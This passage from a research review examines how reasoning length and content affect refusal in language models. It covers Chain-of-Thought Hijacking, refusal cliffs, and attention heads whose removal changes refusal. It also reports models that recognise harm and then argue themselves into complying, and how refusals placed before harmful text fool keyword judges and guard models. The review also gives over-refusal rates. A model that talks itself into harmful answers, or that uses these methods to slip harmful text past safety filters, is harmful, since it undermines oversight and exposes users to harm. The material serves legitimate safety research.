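The selected heads therefore seem to help produce the refusal signal. But Zhao and colleagues measured the refusal component in this test, not the ASR, so it doesn't show that losing these heads makes the model comply. Removing a head is also a far bigger change than the drop of about 17% in the average attention ratio. A more direct test of the explanation would keep these heads' attention to the request steady throughout a long puzzle and check whether the model then refuses.

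### Whether longer reasoning leads to more compliance

If long reasoning causes the attack to succeed, the attack should work less well on a model that reasons only briefly. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-mini with 50 requests at three settings of reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort. These differences could easily be chance.

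Zhao and colleagues note that the effort setting is not the same as the length of the reasoning. The model may also solve the puzzle in its visible answer, so that even at minimal effort the harmful part follows a long harmless passage. But a success rate of 72% at minimal effort suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a long chain of thought before the answer.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) controlled the length of the reasoning more directly. They used 2,500 harmful prompts designed to get around refusals and 2,885 harmless prompts that cautious models tend to refuse. They shortened the reasoning by cutting it off at a fraction of its natural length, and lengthened it by blocking the token that would have ended it.

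Three of the four models tested (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning) tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests as the reasoning approached its natural length. Forcing the models to continue beyond that point made little difference.

These results fit the first increase in the s1-32B pilot, from 27% to 51%, but not the second, from 51% to 80%. Ri and colleagues made models reason past their natural length without changing the prompt, whereas the pilot did so by changing the instruction. The comparison suggests that the instruction accounted for much of the second increase, but it isn't conclusive because the studies tested different models.

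Other tests of open models also found that less reasoning can be safer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the reasoning of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, the ASR fell fairly steadily as the limit dropped from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, and was lowest with reasoning off. On the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, the ASR stayed high until the reasoning was extremely short. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B stayed safe under attack 52.0% of the time with reasoning and 75.6% without it.

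Longer reasoning does not always weaken refusal of plain harmful requests. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave open models reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of plain harmful requests at every budget, and the other models' refusal rates also changed little. So reasoning may weaken refusal more when the prompt already steers the model towards compliance.

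In these length experiments, some models became more compliant while reasoning about the request they received, with no harmless puzzle-solving added. Refusal dilution can't easily explain this, because the reasoning is related to the request. A simpler possible explanation is that the models use the reasoning to work out how to answer.

### Training models to reason about safety

There is also evidence that reasoning strengthens refusal, much of it from OpenAI. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues described how OpenAI trained its o-series models to reason about written safety rules. They started with a reasoning model that had learned to be helpful but seen no safety data. They put the relevant rules in its prompt, had it reason about requests and answer them, and kept the good examples.

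They then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so the model had to learn both what the rules were and how to apply them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules. In earlier safety training, developers used written rules to label or rate responses but didn't teach the model the text of the rules.

OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better and over-refused less than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these are older models now. The comparison also can't show how much the reasoning itself helped, because o1 was trained differently from the others too.

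In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by varying how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. The models' resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily as they reasoned more. The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them which of five reasoning levels it was using. These testers averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, although the averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16.

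More reasoning did not help against an automated attacker that rewrote harmful requests after each failure. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, whatever the level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task, since the attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for information that the model's rules allowed. Their judge still counted the answer as harmful because it compared the answer with the original request. The same ambiguity might help the refined prompts in Chain-of-Thought Hijacking succeed.

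Zaremba and colleagues also found that, at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases with a typical amount. They call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets caught in unproductive loops. Another possible explanation is that harder prompts cause both the long reasoning and the failures. Under either explanation, more reasoning can help on average even if very long reasoning often accompanies a successful attack, which partly reconciles these results with those of Zhao and colleagues.

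More recent evidence is mixed. In Ri and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-20B was the only model that complied with fewer harmful requests as it reasoned more, but it also refused more harmless ones. It was already cautious, with an attack success rate of 26.5% and an over-refusal rate of 44.9%, compared with 86.9% and 6.0% for Qwen3-8B. None of the four models improved on both measures when it reasoned, so reasoning mostly changed how cautious they were rather than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

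Copying deliberative alignment to smaller models also has limits. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reasoning of stronger ones. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each request, many requests that had initially produced an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time.

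Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to behaviour left over from the original models. They had each model generate eight responses and chose the one whose hidden state least resembled that of the original model. This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced performance on mathematics and general knowledge. The method might also help when a long harmless passage comes before a harmful one, but they didn't test this.

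The 2026 studies described here used open models, most of them released in 2025. They don't show how reasoning affects refusal in the leading commercial models of 2026, which are much more capable and had different safety training.

### What the model reasons about

An experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B suggests that the content of the reasoning strongly affects whether the model refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered it towards compliance by shifting its hidden states away from the refusal direction, and varied how they handled the chain of thought.

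| Hidden states | Chain of thought | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | original | 0% |
| Steered towards compliance | original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Steered towards compliance | removed | 70% |
| Steered towards compliance | rewritten by the steered model | 94% |
| Unchanged | taken from the steered model | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to have protected the model. Steering overcame 39% of refusals when that reasoning was in place and 70% when there was no reasoning. In the last row, reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect, leading the unaltered model to answer almost half the requests.

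The 94% also helps explain the 91% that Zhao and colleagues got by ablating the direction in Qwen3-14B. If their model wrote its reasoning during the ablation, the ablation could have worked partly by changing that reasoning. Measuring the refusal component at a single position would then miss part of what determines whether a model refuses.

Yang and colleagues studied only one fairly small model. They also didn't test removing the reasoning without steering, so some of the rise from 39% to 70% could come from the missing reasoning alone, if the model sometimes complies when it can't reason. When they read the text, they found that the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the steered reasoning left them out, but they didn't check this across all the samples.

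*RAPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern without any steering. When reasoning models refused, a larger share of their reasoning was about safety than when a jailbreak succeeded. That share also fell as attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, and a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety. But it suggests that a long puzzle could also help an attacker by making most of the model's reasoning about the puzzle and very little of it about whether to answer.

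Researchers could distinguish that explanation from refusal dilution by placing the same short but careful check of the request after puzzles of different lengths and counting how often the model refuses. If a puzzle only displaces reasoning about safety, the check should restore refusal even after 47,000 tokens. If the harmless tokens dilute the refusal signal, the check should work less well after longer puzzles.

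The model's existing robustness probably matters too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust and the attack's elements are similar to its training data. That could explain why reasoning helped the o1 models against known jailbreaks but made Qwen3-8B more compliant. It would also fit the results for Claude 4 Sonnet, which resisted most of the earlier attacks and then failed against an unfamiliar one.

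On current evidence, reasoning is most likely to strengthen refusal when a model has learned clear safety rules and uses its reasoning to apply them to the request. It is more likely to weaken refusal when the model has had little such training, or when it uses most of its reasoning to complete a task.

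## Where in its reasoning a model settles on refusing or complying

A reasoning model could settle on refusing or complying before it starts to reason, partway through, or just before it answers. The timing matters for two-phase outputs because a model that starts to comply only at the end may write a harmless chain of thought first. Studies of open models have found evidence for all three possibilities, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure a decision.

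### A refusal score for every token

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed refusal through the chain of thought with a linear probe. The probe takes the hidden state hⱼ at token j and returns a refusal score between 0 and 1:

P(refusal | hⱼ) = σ(Wᵀhⱼ + b)

W contains one weight for each entry in the hidden state, and b is a constant. Suppose W = (1, −2) and b = 0. A hidden state of (3, 0.5) gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the score is σ(2), or about 0.88. If the hidden state later becomes (1, 1.5), the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and the score falls to about 0.12.

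To train the probe, the researchers collected refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers to harmless UltraChat prompts. They used the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the marker that closes the reasoning. With 256 examples, the probe reached over 95% validation accuracy.

That accuracy is weaker evidence about the middle of the reasoning than it seems. All the refusals came from harmful requests and all the other answers from harmless ones, so the probe may partly detect a harmful topic instead of an intention to refuse. It was also trained only on the closing position, so it may be less accurate at other positions.

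### The refusal cliff

Yin and colleagues applied the probe to reasoning models from several families, including Qwen, Phi and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its outputs. In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score for harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

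Before the drop, the score was about as high as in better-aligned models. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did relatively well on the safety benchmarks, showed little or no drop, and the score in such models sometimes rose at the end. Even so, Phi-4-Reasoning complied with 47.3% of the harder harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used.

The drop happens at closing tokens that are nearly identical in every response, so the tokens themselves can't explain why it occurs only in some models. They must be drawing on something in the earlier text through attention. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop shrank and the model refused more often, which also suggests that the reasoning contributes to the drop.

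Yin and colleagues conclude that these models intend to refuse until the very end. The low final score is easy to believe, because the probe was trained on that position and the model is about to write its answer. But the high score before it could mean either that the model still intends to refuse, or only that it recognises the request as harmful while already on course to comply.

### Removing the attention heads behind the drop

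To find what causes the cliff, Yin and colleagues calculated what each attention head adds to the hidden state at the closing tokens, with the other heads in its layer set to zero. They put that contribution, Δh, through the probe without the final σ:

s = WᵀΔh + b

A low s means the head pushes towards compliance. Only a small fraction of heads pushed strongly in that direction, and the researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

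Removing about 3% of the attention heads, which would be about 31 of the 1,024 in a model such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but this was partly to be expected, because the probe that produces the score was also used to select the heads. The drop in attack success rate is better evidence because it is measured from the model's answers.

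Removing heads still doesn't prove that the model changes course at the closing tokens. As written, Yin and colleagues' formula for removing a head applies at every position, so the removal could also have changed the reasoning. The test used only harmful requests, so a model that had started refusing everything would have scored just as well. The researchers acknowledge that removing heads can harm other abilities and that models can partly compensate for a missing component.

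### A repair that uses 700 examples

If a model already recognises harmful requests, a little training might be enough to make it act on that recognition. Yin and colleagues scored each training example by the size of its cliff:

MS = I − I′

MS is I − I′, where I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end. An example whose score falls from 0.88 to 0.12 has an MS of 0.76. The researchers then fine-tuned two distilled models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000 in WildJailbreak's training set.

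In the table, the first figure in each pair is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the second is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Training examples | Number | ASR on JailbreakBench | ASR on WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% | 42.7% / 45.4% |
| All | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% | 40.7% / 42.9% |
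| Selected by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% | 40.8% / 43.4% |
| Selected by a guard model | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% | 40.8% / 43.7% |
| Largest cliffs | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% | 41.7% / 44.7% |

The paper gives the share of data used as 1.7% in its abstract and 1.3% in its introduction. The first figure fits 700 out of 40,000 (1.75%), while the second would mean 520 examples and is probably a mistake. The introduction also gives the resulting ASR as below 5%, but the table shows 3% to 6%.

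The repair clearly works with little data, though the model ends up slightly less safe than it does with the full set. It's less clear that choosing examples by their cliffs is the reason, because the comparison has no group of 700 random examples. The results also leave out over-refusal.

### When the first sentence settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied the models' answers instead of an internal score. They gave four open models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five answers from each. A judge scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain of thought has no effect on compliance, scores should vary as much among answers from the same chain as among answers from different chains.

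| Model | Standard deviation across all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation with the reasoning held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning fixed made the answers much more consistent. Some of this consistency is a statistical artefact of small groups. If a single answer out of 25 complies fully, the standard deviation is about 0.20 across all 25 but averages 0.08 within the five groups, whether or not the reasoning mattered. That effect is too small to explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B, and individual prompts provide even stronger evidence. On one prompt, the distilled Llama model always complied after two of its chains of thought and always refused after the other three.

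To find where the outcomes diverged, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the 32 prompts per model for which the choice of reasoning made the most difference. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought, then the first two, and so on, and had the model complete the rest ten times from each point. The outcome often became consistent after one sentence in the distilled Llama model, but more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

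They then started the distilled Llama model's reasoning with different opening sentences. For one harmful request, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 in this model, and 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model. In the published examples, openings that described the request as another person's question nearly always led to refusal. Some other openings left the outcome uncertain, with averages around 0.5.

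Both distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they may have inherited the same links between opening sentences and outcomes. They could also have learned to imitate the look of deliberation without learning to reach decisions through it. The first sentence would then affect the outcome much as the opening words of an ordinary response do, because autoregressive models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. But GPT-OSS-20B differs from the distilled Llama model in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show that distillation is responsible.

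### Predicting the outcome before any reasoning

The outcome is often predictable even earlier. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Across four models, the probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, and its accuracy, averaged over refusals and compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing gives 0.5. The text of the first token alone predicted almost nothing.

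Outcomes also mostly stayed the same when reasoning was turned on, with 70% to 97% of prompts keeping their result, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Ri and colleagues then cut chains of thought at a fifth of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that are refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0.19 when 95% of answers agree. The average was already below 0.2 in every model. They conclude that later reasoning rarely changes an early decision. But the models seem to have answered directly from the cut, so the test shows only that these early answers agreed with one another. They may not match the answers the models would have given after reasoning in full.

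A model's chain of thought can make it look more undecided than it is. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Of these switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

### How well removing the refusal direction works

If refusal depended on a single internal signal, removing that signal should reliably produce compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by removing refusal directions found in two places, the end of the prompt and the reasoning itself. Removing the direction found in the reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate on 487 test prompts from 93.4% to 3.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 60.0% to 7.5%.

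The results were less consistent on 24 requests that all four models had always refused. Average compliance scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Both extremes came from the distilled Llama model, which scored 0.89 with the direction from its reasoning and 0.29 with the one from the end of the prompt. The two directions generally had little in common, so refusal probably depends on more than one signal. General ability also fell, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score on reasoning benchmarks.

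### Models that talk themselves into complying

Even without a jailbreak, some models recognise that a request is harmful and then reason their way to answering it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports this behaviour in open models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. A model might assume that the user has a legitimate purpose or that the question is hypothetical, although nothing in the prompt suggests either.

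On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the original models had an attack success rate below 5%, while the reasoning versions reached 60% to 95%. The judge's threshold was only 2 on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), so these rates may include mildly harmful answers. Self-persuasion appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful cases. In more than 85% of the cases with self-persuasion, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

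Yong and Bach also tested whether the persuading sentences have an effect of their own. In 102 cases, they stopped the model after such a sentence and had it rewrite the sentence until it no longer made excuses for the request, keeping everything before it the same. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed these measures by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state back towards perceiving harm, it refused more often.

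This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between reasoning and answers, though the rewriting test measured internal signals, not how often the model then complied. Self-persuasion doesn't always lead to compliance. After Yong and Bach retrained one model on 50 randomly chosen examples of safety reasoning, it refused over 95% of harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-persuasion. Since 50 random examples were enough for this model, 700 random ones might also have worked in the cliff experiment. The 50 came from the STAR-1 dataset, and Ri and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on STAR-1 raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%.

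*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher rate, based on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the models had recognised the harm and then overridden that judgement. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%.

But their definition is broader. In more than half of these cases, the model had decided that adding a warning would make the answer acceptable. DeepSeek-R1 reinterpreted the request as innocent in only about 41% of its cases. Those make up about 38% of all its unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The warnings also matter here because an answer that puts the warning first is a two-phase output.

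### Whether the three accounts conflict

The studies support three accounts of what happens to refusal during reasoning. In the first, called refusal dilution, the refusal signal fades as harmless reasoning accumulates. In the second, the signal holds until a final drop. In the third, the first sentence largely determines whether the model refuses or complies.

| Account | Study | Models | Prompts |
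|---|---|---|---|
| The signal fades with length | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, GPT-OSS-20B | harmful requests combined with a long harmless puzzle |
| The signal holds, then drops | Yin and colleagues | poorly aligned reasoning models, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 | harmful requests, both plain and disguised |
| The first sentence settles it | Yamaguchi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the openings also tried on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | selected prompts whose outcome varied with the reasoning |

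The first two accounts are compatible. A model working on a puzzle may go thousands of tokens without mentioning the harmful request, whereas a model reasoning about the request keeps returning to it, which could keep the signal high. Zhao and colleagues also took their measurement too early to show a cliff.

The cliff and the decisive first sentence are harder to reconcile, because both appear in distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. If one sentence can commit the model to complying, it's odd for the refusal score to stay high until the end. The simplest explanation is that the score partly measures whether the model recognizes harm, which it can keep doing after it is on course to comply. Self-persuasion shows that a model can recognize harm and still comply. Or the selected prompts may be unusual, and the model may reach its decision differently on most others.

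Another measurement by Ri and colleagues fits the first explanation. They compared the hidden states of responses that ended in refusal with those of responses that ended in compliance. The two groups were well separated at the start and end of the reasoning, but much less so in the middle. This would be expected if both groups show signs of recognising harm in the middle. But chains of thought also vary more in content there, which could hide a real difference between the groups. Running the cliff probe separately on chains of thought with decisive refusing and complying openings would be a more direct test.

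All these results come from open models released by 2025, because the internal measurements need access to hidden states.

### Harmless reasoning and harmful reasoning

A refusal cliff doesn't necessarily produce a two-phase output, because a model can have a high refusal score while its reasoning already contains harmful details. Yong and Bach judged only the final answers, as did Yamaguchi and colleagues, so their results don't show how often harmless reasoning came before a harmful answer.

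Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared reasoning and answers more directly. They ran classifiers for harmful text on the reasoning of open models to predict whether the answer would be safe. For the model s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT, the classifiers had an F1 score of about 52, compared with 27 for guessing. F1 combines the share of safe answers a method finds with how often it is right when it predicts one. Models often gave harmful answers after reasoning that looked safe, and safe answers after harmful reasoning.

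A probe on the hidden states did better, with an F1 of 69. Its score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end, so in these models the later reasoning carried information about the outcome that the prompt alone did not. Seven computer science students did worse than the probe at predicting 60 answers from the reasoning, and those who had studied labelled examples beforehand did worse than those who had not.

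## How a safe opening misleads automated judges and filters

Two-phase outputs are hard for judges to label because the opening suggests one verdict and the ending another. A judge can pass a harmful response because it opens with a refusal, or count a harmless one as a successful attack because it never refuses. Developers also use some of these judges to filter what users see, so wrongly passing a response can let harmful text reach users.

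### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses one as its main measure. A successful response must be at least ten characters long, must not start with an error or provider-block message, and must contain none of 30 refusal phrases. The rule costs nothing to run, which helps when there are about 215,000 responses to label.

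A keyword rule checks a response for refusal wording, not for harm. It therefore counts a response as safe if the model refuses and then complies, and as a successful attack if the model gives security advice and stops before writing anything harmful. The rule can also mistake harmless advice for a refusal. Wu and colleagues use a refusal list to decide whether to retry their Sugar-Coated Poison attack, and that list includes common negative words that advice about what to avoid would naturally contain.

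Guard models learn from labelled pairs of requests and responses. The third kind of judge is a general language model with written grading instructions. The instructions from the StrongREJECT benchmark ask whether the response refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the resulting score as

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

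A response with top marks for both qualities scores 1 if r = 0. But if the judge mistakes an opening refusal for a refusal of the whole request, r = 1 and the score is 0, no matter how detailed the rest is.

### How often judges agree with people

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known comparison of judges. They collected 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples, and used the majority vote of three experts as the correct label for each jailbreak response. Wu and colleagues report the same results in their appendix, add GPT-3.5 Turbo to the comparison, and use it to choose GPT-4 as their judge.

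The individual experts' error rates imply that 110 of the 300 responses were harmful, a true rate of 36.7%. The last column of the table shows the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from that figure.

| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
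| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.4% | 17.6% | 21.3% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |

These judges are all old now, but newer tests still find the keyword rule unreliable. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword judge agreed with people on 62% of 100 responses, compared with 92% for GPT-4. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an extreme case, in which attacks that translate requests into less common languages had an average ASR of 96.0% under a keyword rule and 2.7% under Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT instructions. For one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

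Newer judges can agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. *GuidedBench* (2025) found that three language models agreed with two human experts between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. The best judge in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reached 92.3% accuracy with 5.8% false positives.

### What judge errors do to a success rate

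If α is the true share of harmful responses, a judge will on average report

reported ASR = (1 − FNR) × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where FNR and FPR are its false negative and false positive rates. With the keyword rule's error rates, an attack that never works would get an ASR of 64% and one that always works would get 91%. GPT-4's range is much wider, from 10% to 91%, so it separates good attacks from bad ones far better.

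A judge's errors can also cancel out in the overall rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 would both give a rate of about 40% on the 300 responses, although GPT-3.5 Turbo mislabeled almost twice as many. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge labels individual responses correctly.

False positives matter most when few attacks succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) applied three sets of labels to the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model and got success rates of 4.4%, 0.3% and 0.12%. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all the responses that one judge labeled as successes were false positives.

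Using the formula to correct published results may be unreliable, because error rates from one set of responses may not apply to another. With a false negative rate of 9.1%, GPT-4 should report a success rate of at most about 91%, yet Wu and colleagues' attack scored 100% on two models. Either GPT-4 missed no harmful responses there, or it wrongly counted every failed attack as a success. Either way, its error rates on those two-phase outputs differed from its rates on the 300 responses, which mostly came from other kinds of attack.

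Wu and colleagues' judge also may not have checked responses against the original harmful request. According to their appendix, the judge's instructions include the "attack prompt" as the task. If this means the full Sugar-Coated Poison prompt, the judge checked responses against that prompt instead.

### A refusal placed before harmful text

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested misleading openings directly by adding them to 300 harmful responses and checking whether eight judges changed their verdicts. The original text stayed the same, so a change from "unsafe" to "safe" should be a mistake by the judge. The table shows how often three kinds of opening changed a correct verdict for some of the judges.

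| Judge | Refusal | Disclaimer | Claim of an educational purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions to grade only content | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 2.2% | 12.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict only 0.5% of the time when given the same response again, so the 19.9% rate is far more than random variation would produce. Taking the majority of three verdicts only lowered the rate to 18.2%.

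Better instructions helped much more. The general instructions already included a warning that a response can refuse and still be unsafe, but a shorter set, with an instruction to ignore tone and framing, cut the errors more than tenfold. The two strongest judges in the table were barely affected even with the general instructions, so choosing a suitable model can also solve most of the problem.

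A warning at the end, by contrast, never changed a correct "unsafe" verdict, and it led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful responses it had missed without the warning. This suggests that openings mislead judges more than endings do, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test the same text in both positions. The opening refusal they used also introduced the harmful text as hypothetical, and that framing may have caused some of the errors.

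The wording of a response can also affect which of two sources a judge prefers. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic language alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining several models into a jury reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Both studies examine wording, and in Zhou and colleagues' test the harmful text began after a sentence or two. Neither shows how judges handle 300 tokens of useful, harmless advice followed by harmful content, which is closer to what Sugar-Coated Poison produces.

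### How guard models learn to trust refusals

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, trace the problem in guard models to their training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, they found that 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts were refusals, and none of these refusals was labeled "harmful". In a second set, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful".

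In the datasets used to train guards, responses that contain refusals are usually labeled harmless. This is probably because developers often get harmless responses from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training, which rarely do. A guard could correctly label 89% of WildGuardMix's responses to harmful prompts just by checking whether they contain a refusal, so training on such data does little to teach the guard that a response can contain a refusal and still be harmful.

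To test whether guards rely on this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a refusal to harmful responses without changing the rest of the text. They tried three common refusals and measured

detection failure rate = (harmful responses the guard flags at first but misses after at least one of the three refusals) / (all harmful responses)

If a guard flags 70 of 100 harmful responses and the refusals make it miss 20 of those 70, its detection failure rate is 20%. The 30 it missed without the refusals don't count as failures.

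Any extra sentence might change a borderline verdict, so the researchers repeated the test with three control sentences that contained no refusal. One offered the information, one mentioned safety and one stated an unrelated fact. The table shows how nine guards judged the 282 harmful responses in WildGuardTest with the added sentence at the start.

| Guard | Training data | Flagged before any change | Failures with refusals | Failures with controls |
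|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | not public | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | not public | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | not public | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | not public | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
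| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard did worst. It would miss more than half of the harmful responses it normally flags if an attacker could choose the most effective of the three refusals. For the two Nemotron guards, refusals caused barely more failures than the controls.

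Smaller guard models were generally more vulnerable. In each of the three families, the smaller version failed 6 to 7 percentage points more often than the larger one, averaged over two datasets and three positions of the refusal in the response. Refusals in the middle or at the end also fooled the guards, sometimes more often than refusals at the start. A refusal at the end made Llama Guard 3 1B miss 39% of the harmful responses in the Aegis2 test set. This weakness therefore differs from shallow alignment, which depends on a response's opening words.

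The meaning of the added text mattered too. Complete refusals misled WildGuard more than partial ones, and a fragment that shared words with a refusal but didn't refuse anything had no effect. WildGuard seems to have learned to recognize refusals and to label the whole response safe when it contains one.

The differences between guards fit the training-data explanation but don't prove it, because the guards also differ in design and base model. A stronger test would be to train the same guard twice, once on WildGuardMix and once on a version of it that includes harmful responses containing refusals.

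### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards without retraining them. Their method searches for a small set of attention heads and neurons that produce the mistaken verdicts. It attaches an on/off switch to each component and trains the switches towards two goals: the guard should still give its normal, correct answers with the chosen components off, and a copy that keeps only those components should reproduce the mistakes. A penalty keeps the chosen set small. The researchers then disable that set permanently.

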